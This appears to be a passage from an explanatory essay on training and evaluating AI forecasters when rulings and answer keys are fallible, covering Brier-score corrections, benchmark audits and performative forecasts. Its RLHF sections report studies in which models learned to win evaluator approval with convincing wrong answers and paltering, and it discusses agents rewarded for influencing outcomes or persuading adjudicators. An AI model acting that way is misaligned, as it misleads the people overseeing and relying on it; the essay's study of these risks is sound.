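A forecaster can have more than one honest forecast to choose from. In another version of the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues describe readers whose reactions produce fixed points at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 0.10 and 0.90, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the future in which the bank probably survives. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) treats this as an opportunity, noting that developers can choose a loss function that encourages good outcomes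 as well as accuracy. They then have to decide which outcomes are good, and the forecast serves to influence the outcome as well as predict it.

### When training rewards influence

A model trained on replayed questions has no incentive during training to influence the ruling. The Myrnohrad market settled in 2025, so a model's prediction in 2026 can't change the map or the payout. The model may still learn from labels that other people have manipulated.

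When a question is still undecided, it matters which forecasts people see. Suppose a company publishes one forecast but keeps eight others private and scores those eight against the ruling. None of the eight affected the ruling, so training can't reward any of them for influence. Now suppose the company shows each of the eight to customers in a different city and scores it against what happens there. If a confident forecast makes its own city's outcome more predictable, it earns more reward, and the update strengthens whatever reasoning produced it, even if the model didn't plan to influence the outcome.

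Oesterheld and colleagues recommend a similar separation. The developer records the outcomes that follow one forecast, treats their distribution as fixed, and finds the best forecast for it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to a fixed point without rewarding the model for choosing which one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and outcomes don't react too strongly to the model. If they do, the forecasts may never settle.

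The incentive is more direct when a model interacts with the adjudicator. An agent that researches a disputed market could also write the evidence that UMA's voters read before voting. If its reward depends on the settlement, writing persuasively can increase that reward as much as forecasting correctly.

### Approval as the ruling

The most common version of this problem comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and training then makes the first model more likely to produce answers that the second one scores highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as the dominant technique for fitting language models to human goals and values. The ruling here is a person's approval of an answer, and the person reads that answer before ruling.

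Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The model's approval rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%. If it learns to write wrong answers so convincingly that evaluators approve 60% of them, the rate rises to 78%. To reach 78% without misleading evaluators more often, it would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to 80%. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and on hard questions, writing convincing wrong answers may be easier to learn.

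In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this with people who had only a few minutes to check each answer to difficult reading and programming questions. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers and accepted wrong answers more often, but the model had not become better at the tasks. The time limit matters because evaluators who could run more tests on a program would catch more of its faults.

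*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looked at the language this kind of training produces. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. These measures cover style and honesty rather than correctness, so they don't replicate the 2024 result, but they suggest how a model could raise its approval without becoming more accurate. Checking each sentence against the facts would not catch paltering.

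### Removing stakes, adding sources and hiding forecasts

Platforms could bar anyone with a bet from ruling on it, but a ban is hard to enforce when voters are anonymous and one person can use several wallets. A voter known as Scout, who admitted voting on markets where he had positions, told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He had an interest in saying so, but traders probably know the rules of their markets better than most people. Paying knowledgeable people a fixed fee to decide would meet his objection, though it would cost money. At Kalshi, staff rather than token holders settle the markets, but a company still has reason to prefer the settlement that brings fewer complaints.

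Using several sources makes tampering harder. If a temperature market settled on the median of three stations, heating one sensor would rarely change the result by much. Polymarket responded in Paris by switching to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget, according to NPR, which leaves the market dependent on a single device. News reports are less independent than thermometers. One bettor complained to Fabian that the Economic Times, an Indian news site, was already quoting Fabian's report. If Fabian had changed his article, other outlets could have repeated the change and seemed to confirm it independently.

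Waiting also helps. The false advance at Myrnohrad was gone from the institute's map by the next morning, and the institute now marks the map as provisional until the day's changes are final. Traders want quick payouts, but a developer who builds a training set months later can check whether the source still supports the settlement.

A developer can keep forecasts from influencing a ruling by withholding them until it is issued, but then they are useless as warnings. One compromise is to have the model predict what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, an idea that Oesterheld and colleagues trace to earlier work on AI "oracles". For example, the developer could withhold a random tenth of the forecasts and train only on those. In the bank example, assuming that an unseen forecast has the same effect as a forecast of zero, the model would learn to answer 0.15. That is correct if nobody sees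 the forecast, but once the newspaper prints it, the probability of a run is 0.1875.

Developers can't protect RLHF by keeping answers secret from evaluators, because evaluators have to read an answer to approve it. Developers can instead give evaluators more time and better tools, and mix in questions whose correct answers are already known. If evaluators become more likely to approve wrong answers to those questions during training, the model is getting better at persuading them. This check covers only the kinds of questions that someone has been able to answer independently.

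## Measuring performance against fallible rulings

Developers compare forecasting models by averaging each model's Brier score over the same settled questions. If some of the recorded answers are wrong, the averages are wrong too. To judge whether one model's lead is real, a reader needs to know roughly how many answers are wrong and whether the mistakes favour one of the models.

Many published scores come without that estimate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov scored their 100 questions against Polymarket's settlements, which they describe as "independent of any judge, curator, or evaluator". They wanted to avoid having a language model grade the answers, and they did, but token holders vote on the disputed ones. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) took 3,000 questions from Polymarket and assumed that financial settlement filters out the ambiguous ones.

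### A benchmark that AI agents wrote and settled

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, did estimate the error. In their system, AI agents write forecasting questions and settle them a few months later. Starting from 2,000 news articles and 500 company revenue forecasts, agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents rated each question on quality, clarity and how easily an agent could settle it, and the researchers kept only questions with top marks on all three. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, with deadlines up to 31 December 2025.

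The largest groups of questions were on regulatory and policy actions (337), US government and public policy (189), macroeconomics and markets (176), international security and diplomacy (168), court cases and investigations (150) and diplomacy over the war in Gaza (121). The rest covered sports, hurricanes, Iran's nuclear programme, space launches, climate negotiations and elections. Some were about constitutive rulings, such as whether a British sentencing bill would receive Royal Assent by the end of the year. Others depended on a published figure, such as whether US customs would report seizing at least 800 pounds of fentanyl in November.

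In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer and were told to read the criteria in an "extremely literal" way. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. The system settled 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source.

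An expert forecaster then settled a random sample of 100 questions by hand and found four errors, a raw error rate of 4%. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and the system should have annulled two other questions. Bosse and colleagues report 4.9% (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) because their method in effect adds one wrong and one right answer to the sample, which gives 5/102. An earlier system that settled questions with AI web searches had an error rate of 1–5%, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

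The expert would have annulled three of the 100 questions. In all three, the source named in the question did not have the data, in one case because the government shutdown had stopped data collection. The researchers estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus. The interval around their estimate (1.1% to 8.4%) includes 8%, though they see the comparison as strong support for their method. They also hired other forecasters to rate 149 of the questions, and these forecasters rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The agents' questions may be clearer than Metaculus's, but a sample of 100 is too small to show this.

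### How wrong answers change a Brier score

Let d be the distance between a forecast and the correct answer. A forecast of 0.8 has a d of 0.2 if the answer is yes and 0.8 if it is no. The Brier score for one question is d². If the answer key is wrong, the distance becomes 1 − d and the score becomes (1 − d)², which is higher by 1 − 2d. So if a random fraction e of the answers is wrong, the expected score is

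B + e(1 − 2d),

where B is the average score against the correct answers and d is now the average distance.

A missed annulment doesn't reverse an answer, so e should count only the two wrong answers in the sample. With the same allowance for chance, e is 3/102, or about 3%. If d is 0.25, wrong answers add 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 to a model's score. This equals the gap between the two best models that Bosse and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro (0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149).

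Random errors probably didn't create that gap, though. Both models answered the same questions, so the errors raise both scores by similar amounts. The gap changes only by 2e times the difference between their values of d. If d were 0.22 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.28 for GPT-5, the errors would add 0.0168 to Gemini's score and 0.0132 to GPT-5's, making Gemini's lead look slightly smaller. For errors to create the whole 0.015 lead, GPT-5's d would have to be 0.25 lower than Gemini's, which is implausible for two models with similar scores.

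Errors in the recorded answers worsen a confident forecaster's score more than a cautious one's. Suppose one forecaster gives 60% to the correct answer on every question, and another is always certain and correct on 84% of questions. Both have a true Brier score of 0.16. If 3% of the recorded answers are wrong, the cautious forecaster's score rises to 0.166 and the certain one's to 0.180. A reader would wrongly conclude that the cautious forecaster was better.

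A small difference between models' scores means little unless few of the recorded answers are wrong. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1 on the same questions. If 3% of the recorded answers were wrong and the newer model's forecasts were on average 0.15 closer to the true outcomes, random errors in the answers would explain the whole difference. If only 0.3% were wrong, which is about the share of Polymarket markets that traders dispute, random errors could not explain it, however much the models differed in confidence.

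Resampling the questions doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key, because every resample uses the same key. Bosse and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of their questions, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in every one, so its lead doesn't depend on a few lucky questions. Any mistakes in the key would still affect the ranking.

### Correcting the score

A developer who knows e can estimate the score against the correct answers. If B′ and d′ are the average score and distance measured against the recorded answers, then

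B = B′ − e(1 − 2d′)/(1 − 2e).

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives this correction for an adjudicator with the same error rate in both directions. It requires errors to be independent of the forecasts, which is often untrue for questions with a numerical threshold. If the question is whether job growth exceeded 50,000, a survey can easily give the wrong answer when true growth is 52,000, but is unlikely to when it is 250,000. Errors therefore cluster in close cases, where good forecasts tend to be near 0.5. In those cases d is also near 0.5, so 1 − 2d is near zero and the errors hardly change the average. The same number of errors about obscure official records could add far more to the average, because forecasters may be nearly certain of the answers and right.

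*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) deals with this problem in forecasts of extreme heat. It adapts Ferro's 2017 correction by estimating the error rates separately for ten ranges of the forecast. The corrected score is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score against the true weather, but it is no longer proper, because a forecaster could gain by moving a forecast into a range with a more favourable correction. Developers can therefore use it to report performance but shouldn't use it as a training reward. The paper also treats the corrected score as unreliable when s − f is below 0.05, because the observations then barely distinguish the event from its absence.

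### When the errors favour one model

Gemini 3 Pro resolved most of the questions and also topped the ranking. If it makes the same mistakes in both roles, its wrong forecasts will be scored as right. Suppose it wrongly resolves a question as no. A forecaster who gave a probability of 0.1 then gets a Brier score of 0.01 instead of 0.81 (lower is better), while one who gave 0.5 gets 0.25 either way. If this happened on 1.9% of the questions, the first forecaster's average score would improve by 0.015, which is the size of Gemini's lead.

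In one case that Bosse and colleagues describe, the agents had to determine whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. They couldn't easily search the database that held the answer, and they got it wrong because they took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had happened. A forecaster that expects only newsworthy events to happen might make the same mistake, and it would be scored as correct.

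Shared mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole lead, because GPT-5 had done the background research for both models' forecasts in October, and the expert found one false yes and one false no rather than a run of false noes. Having another company's model settle all 1,499 questions would test this directly by showing whether the ranking changes.

### Leaving questions out

Annulling an unclear question removes a doubtful answer from the test, but it also makes the test less like normal use. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on 920 clear questions and would score 0.30 on 80 unclear ones if somebody settled them. If a benchmark annuls the unclear questions, the reported score is 0.15, but someone who relies on the model for all 1,000 gets an average of 0.162.

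Exclusions also change the mix of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that a forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for even chances and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. With 50 questions of each kind, the average is 0.149. If the developer annuls ten of the even-chance questions, the average falls to 0.138, although the forecasts have not improved.

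In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) let an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi for 26 days with $200. They excluded a market for the best AI model of the month because of its adjudicator. The contract would pay if a certain version of Claude was "the top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026, but its rule didn't name a leaderboard. Leaderboards can disagree, so the answer depended on which one the operator chose. Later versions of the contract name the LMArena leaderboard.

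The exclusion is reasonable in a test of betting strategies, because the researchers wanted to know whether good forecasts lead to profits, but it would be a mistake in a test of how well an agent handles trading on Kalshi, where traders do encounter such contracts. A researcher who excludes a market after learning its outcome can also improve the result without meaning to, especially in a small trial. The agent's return was 80%, but only 24% without its three best and three worst trades.

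Developers can keep unclear questions in the test by asking forecasters for the probabilities of yes, no and annulled. A forecaster would then get credit for realising in September 2025 that a government shutdown might stop a survey.

### Changing the named adjudicator

The trading agent made one of its best trades by predicting what an institution's report would show rather than how much oil there would be. The contract asked whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would hold more than 415 million barrels on 1 April 2026. The reserve had held 415.44 million for weeks, but the government had announced a release of 172 million, and traders expected the level to fall below 415 million. The agent agreed at first, but then noticed that the official weekly report counts the oil at 7 a.m. on Fridays, and that the government had awarded the first contracts for the release only on Friday 27 March.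 It bought yes shares at 12 cents, and the next report showed 415.44 million. The agent made a net $45.65 on this market, more than a quarter of its profit for the whole trial.

Developers can test for this kind of knowledge by asking the same question with different adjudicators. In the oil example, they could ask both what the next weekly report will show and how much oil the reserve will physically hold at midnight on 1 April. A model that distinguishes between them should give different forecasts.

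To test whether a model predicts the ruling when asked about the event, developers should keep the question the same and change only who will rule on it. In the earlier example of the two inspection offices, a factory had a true leak probability of 0.30. When asked whether a leak will happen, a model that predicts the outcome gives 0.30 whichever office the file names, while one that predicts the ruling gives 0.32 for the northern office and 0.187 for the southern one. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, developers should repeat each version several times and check that the shift is larger than this variation.

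A shift in the forecast can mislead if the adjudicator's name carries real information. Southern factories may be older, for example, and a model that has learned this should raise its forecast when the southern office is named. Courts that assign judges at random avoid this problem. A forecast that doesn't shift can also mislead, because a model that never learned to tell the offices apart may have learned their average error and would then forecast about 0.25 for both. The test can't be run on models trained on a single judge, such as Zambrano's specialists, because their inputs don't include the judge's name.

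### Scoring revised and overturned rulings

When an institution changes a ruling, developers can score the original forecast against both answers. In at least six months of 2025, the first payroll release showed growth of 50,000 jobs or more, but the figures as of March 2026 showed growth below that level. A model that gave a probability of 0.8 to growth of at least 50,000 jobs in each of those months would score 0.04 against the first releases and 0.64 against the later figures.

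That result would suggest that the model predicts first releases, but a model that was too optimistic about hiring would get the same scores. To tell the two apart, the developer needs cases where the figures were revised upward, as most were in 2021. If the model's forecasts are also closer to the first releases than to the revised figures in those cases, optimism can't be the reason.

Reversed rulings tend to be close calls, and even a model that only predicts rulings makes less confident forecasts for them. Suppose a model's forecasts average 0.80 for yes rulings that stood and 0.60 for yes rulings that the institution later reversed. The gap may reflect the errors in the reversed rulings, or only how close those cases were. Forecasts below 0.5 for the reversed cases, or lower than those for equally close cases that stood, would be better evidence that the forecasts reflect the errors.

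The later ruling isn't always nearer the truth. An appeal court may overturn a conviction because of a procedural mistake, which doesn't show that the defendant was innocent. People with good lawyers are also more likely to win an appeal, so overturned convictions aren't a random sample of wrong ones. The model's training data must also end before the reversal, or the model may reproduce the outcome from that data instead of predicting it.

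### Auditing a random sample

The most direct test is to audit a random sample of cases. An auditor who hasn't seen the rulings or the forecasts establishes what happened in each case, and the developer scores the model against both the rulings and the auditor's answers. If the errors in the rulings are random, an outcome predictor with d below 0.5 should score better against the auditor's answers. A model that scores better against the rulings has probably learned some of the adjudicator's mistakes.

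An auditor who relies on the same faulty source as the adjudicator will repeat its mistakes. Some disputes, such as the one over whether Zelensky wore a suit, have no factual answer for an auditor to find.

The expert Bosse and colleagues hired averaged 13 minutes per question with AI help, and took up to 55 minutes for the hardest. The table shows the cost at that speed and how precise the estimate would be if 4% of the sampled answers were wrong.

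| Questions audited | Time | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22 hours | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 400 | 87 hours | 2.5% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 217 hours | 3.0% to 5.4% |

Auditing 100 questions is enough to show whether wrong rulings are rare or common. Distinguishing a model that predicts outcomes from one that predicts rulings takes many more, because the most informative cases are those where the audit contradicts the ruling. If 2% of the rulings are wrong, auditing 100 questions would turn up about two such cases. Finding 30 would require auditing about 1,500 questions, which is the entire benchmark and would take one person eight working weeks.

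Developers can save time by auditing doubtful rulings more heavily. Checking all 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed would take about 28 hours and would probably find a large share of the errors. Developers would also have to check a random sample of the other 1,368 questions and give each sampled question more weight in the estimate. In a sample of 137, for example, each would count as about ten questions.

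### Checking only the disagreements

Checking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree makes the model look better than it is, although it saves even more time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned companies against this practice, called *discrepant resolution*, in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests.

In the guidance's example, researchers compare a new test with an older, imperfect one on 220 people. The two agree on 211 people, or 95.9%. A more reliable method shows that the new test was right about eight of the other nine. If the researchers correct the older test's results for those eight, agreement rises to 219 of 220, or 99.5%. But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and nobody checked those seven results. The new test was right about 212 people, or 96.4%.

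The corrections can only raise the new test's agreement, because they can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA notes that even a coin flip would raise it. In the example, settling the nine disagreements by coin flip would bring agreement to about 98% on average.

A developer who rechecks only the questions where a model did badly can also make its Brier score look better than it should. Suppose 30 of 1,000 recorded answers are wrong. On 15 of them, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and scored 0.81. On the other 15, it gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and scored 0.01. Correcting all 30 would leave its average unchanged, but correcting only the first 15 would improve the average by 0.012.

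In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell from titles and abstracts which of 790 references belonged in a medical review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. The original answer key marked 98 as relevant. The researchers rechecked a label only if all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or all ten of GPT-5, contradicted it. Two reviewers, who could see the models' answers, then changed five labels in the key from "include" to "exclude".

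With 100 references per prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 1.00, so it found essentially all of the 93 references still marked as relevant. If it rejected the five that the reviewers had relabelled as irrelevant, its sensitivity against the original key would have been about 95%. The study also tested two smaller models, but their answers were not used to choose which labels the reviewers checked, so the corrections may have favoured the larger models in the comparison.

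Fagerberg and colleagues say the five labels were probably not mistakes in the original review. The original reviewers had kept related publications, such as protocols and sub-studies, that a strict reading of the criteria would exclude. The researchers wanted to test the strict reading, and they were mainly interested in how performance changes with the number of references per prompt, which the corrections affect less. But a strict reading should apply to all 790 references, and it might also have changed labels on which the models and the original reviewers agreed.

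The FDA recommends checking at least some of the cases where the two results agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also finds that experts typically advise against discrepant resolution, and lists methods for correcting a test's results when the error rates of the imperfect standard are known. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, took another acceptable approach. It investigated the disagreements and reported the findings, but calculated the test's performance from the original results.

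### What to publish with a score

Readers can judge a score much better if they know who ruled on the questions, which version of the evidence they used, how long after the events they ruled, how many questions they annulled and how often they were wrong. Bosse and colleagues give enough detail to fill in all five:

| Item | Their benchmark |
|---|---|
| Adjudicator | Three Gemini 3 Pro agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties |
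| Vintage | Mostly web pages as they stood on 15–22 January 2026 |
| Delay | At least two weeks after each question's deadline, so no answers came only from questions that settled early |
| Annulments | 5 of 1,499 by the system, and 3 of 100 by the human expert |
| Estimated ruling error | 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%), half of it from missed annulments |

Developers should also publish the average distance d′, so that readers can work out how much a given error rate would change the score. If the questions come from several institutions, developers should estimate each one's error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions depend on an institution that is wrong 20% of the time, and the rest depend on institutions that are wrong 1% of the time. The overall error rate is only 2.9%, but a model that learned to predict the first institution's mistakes could gain more from those 100 questions than from better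 forecasts on the other 900.
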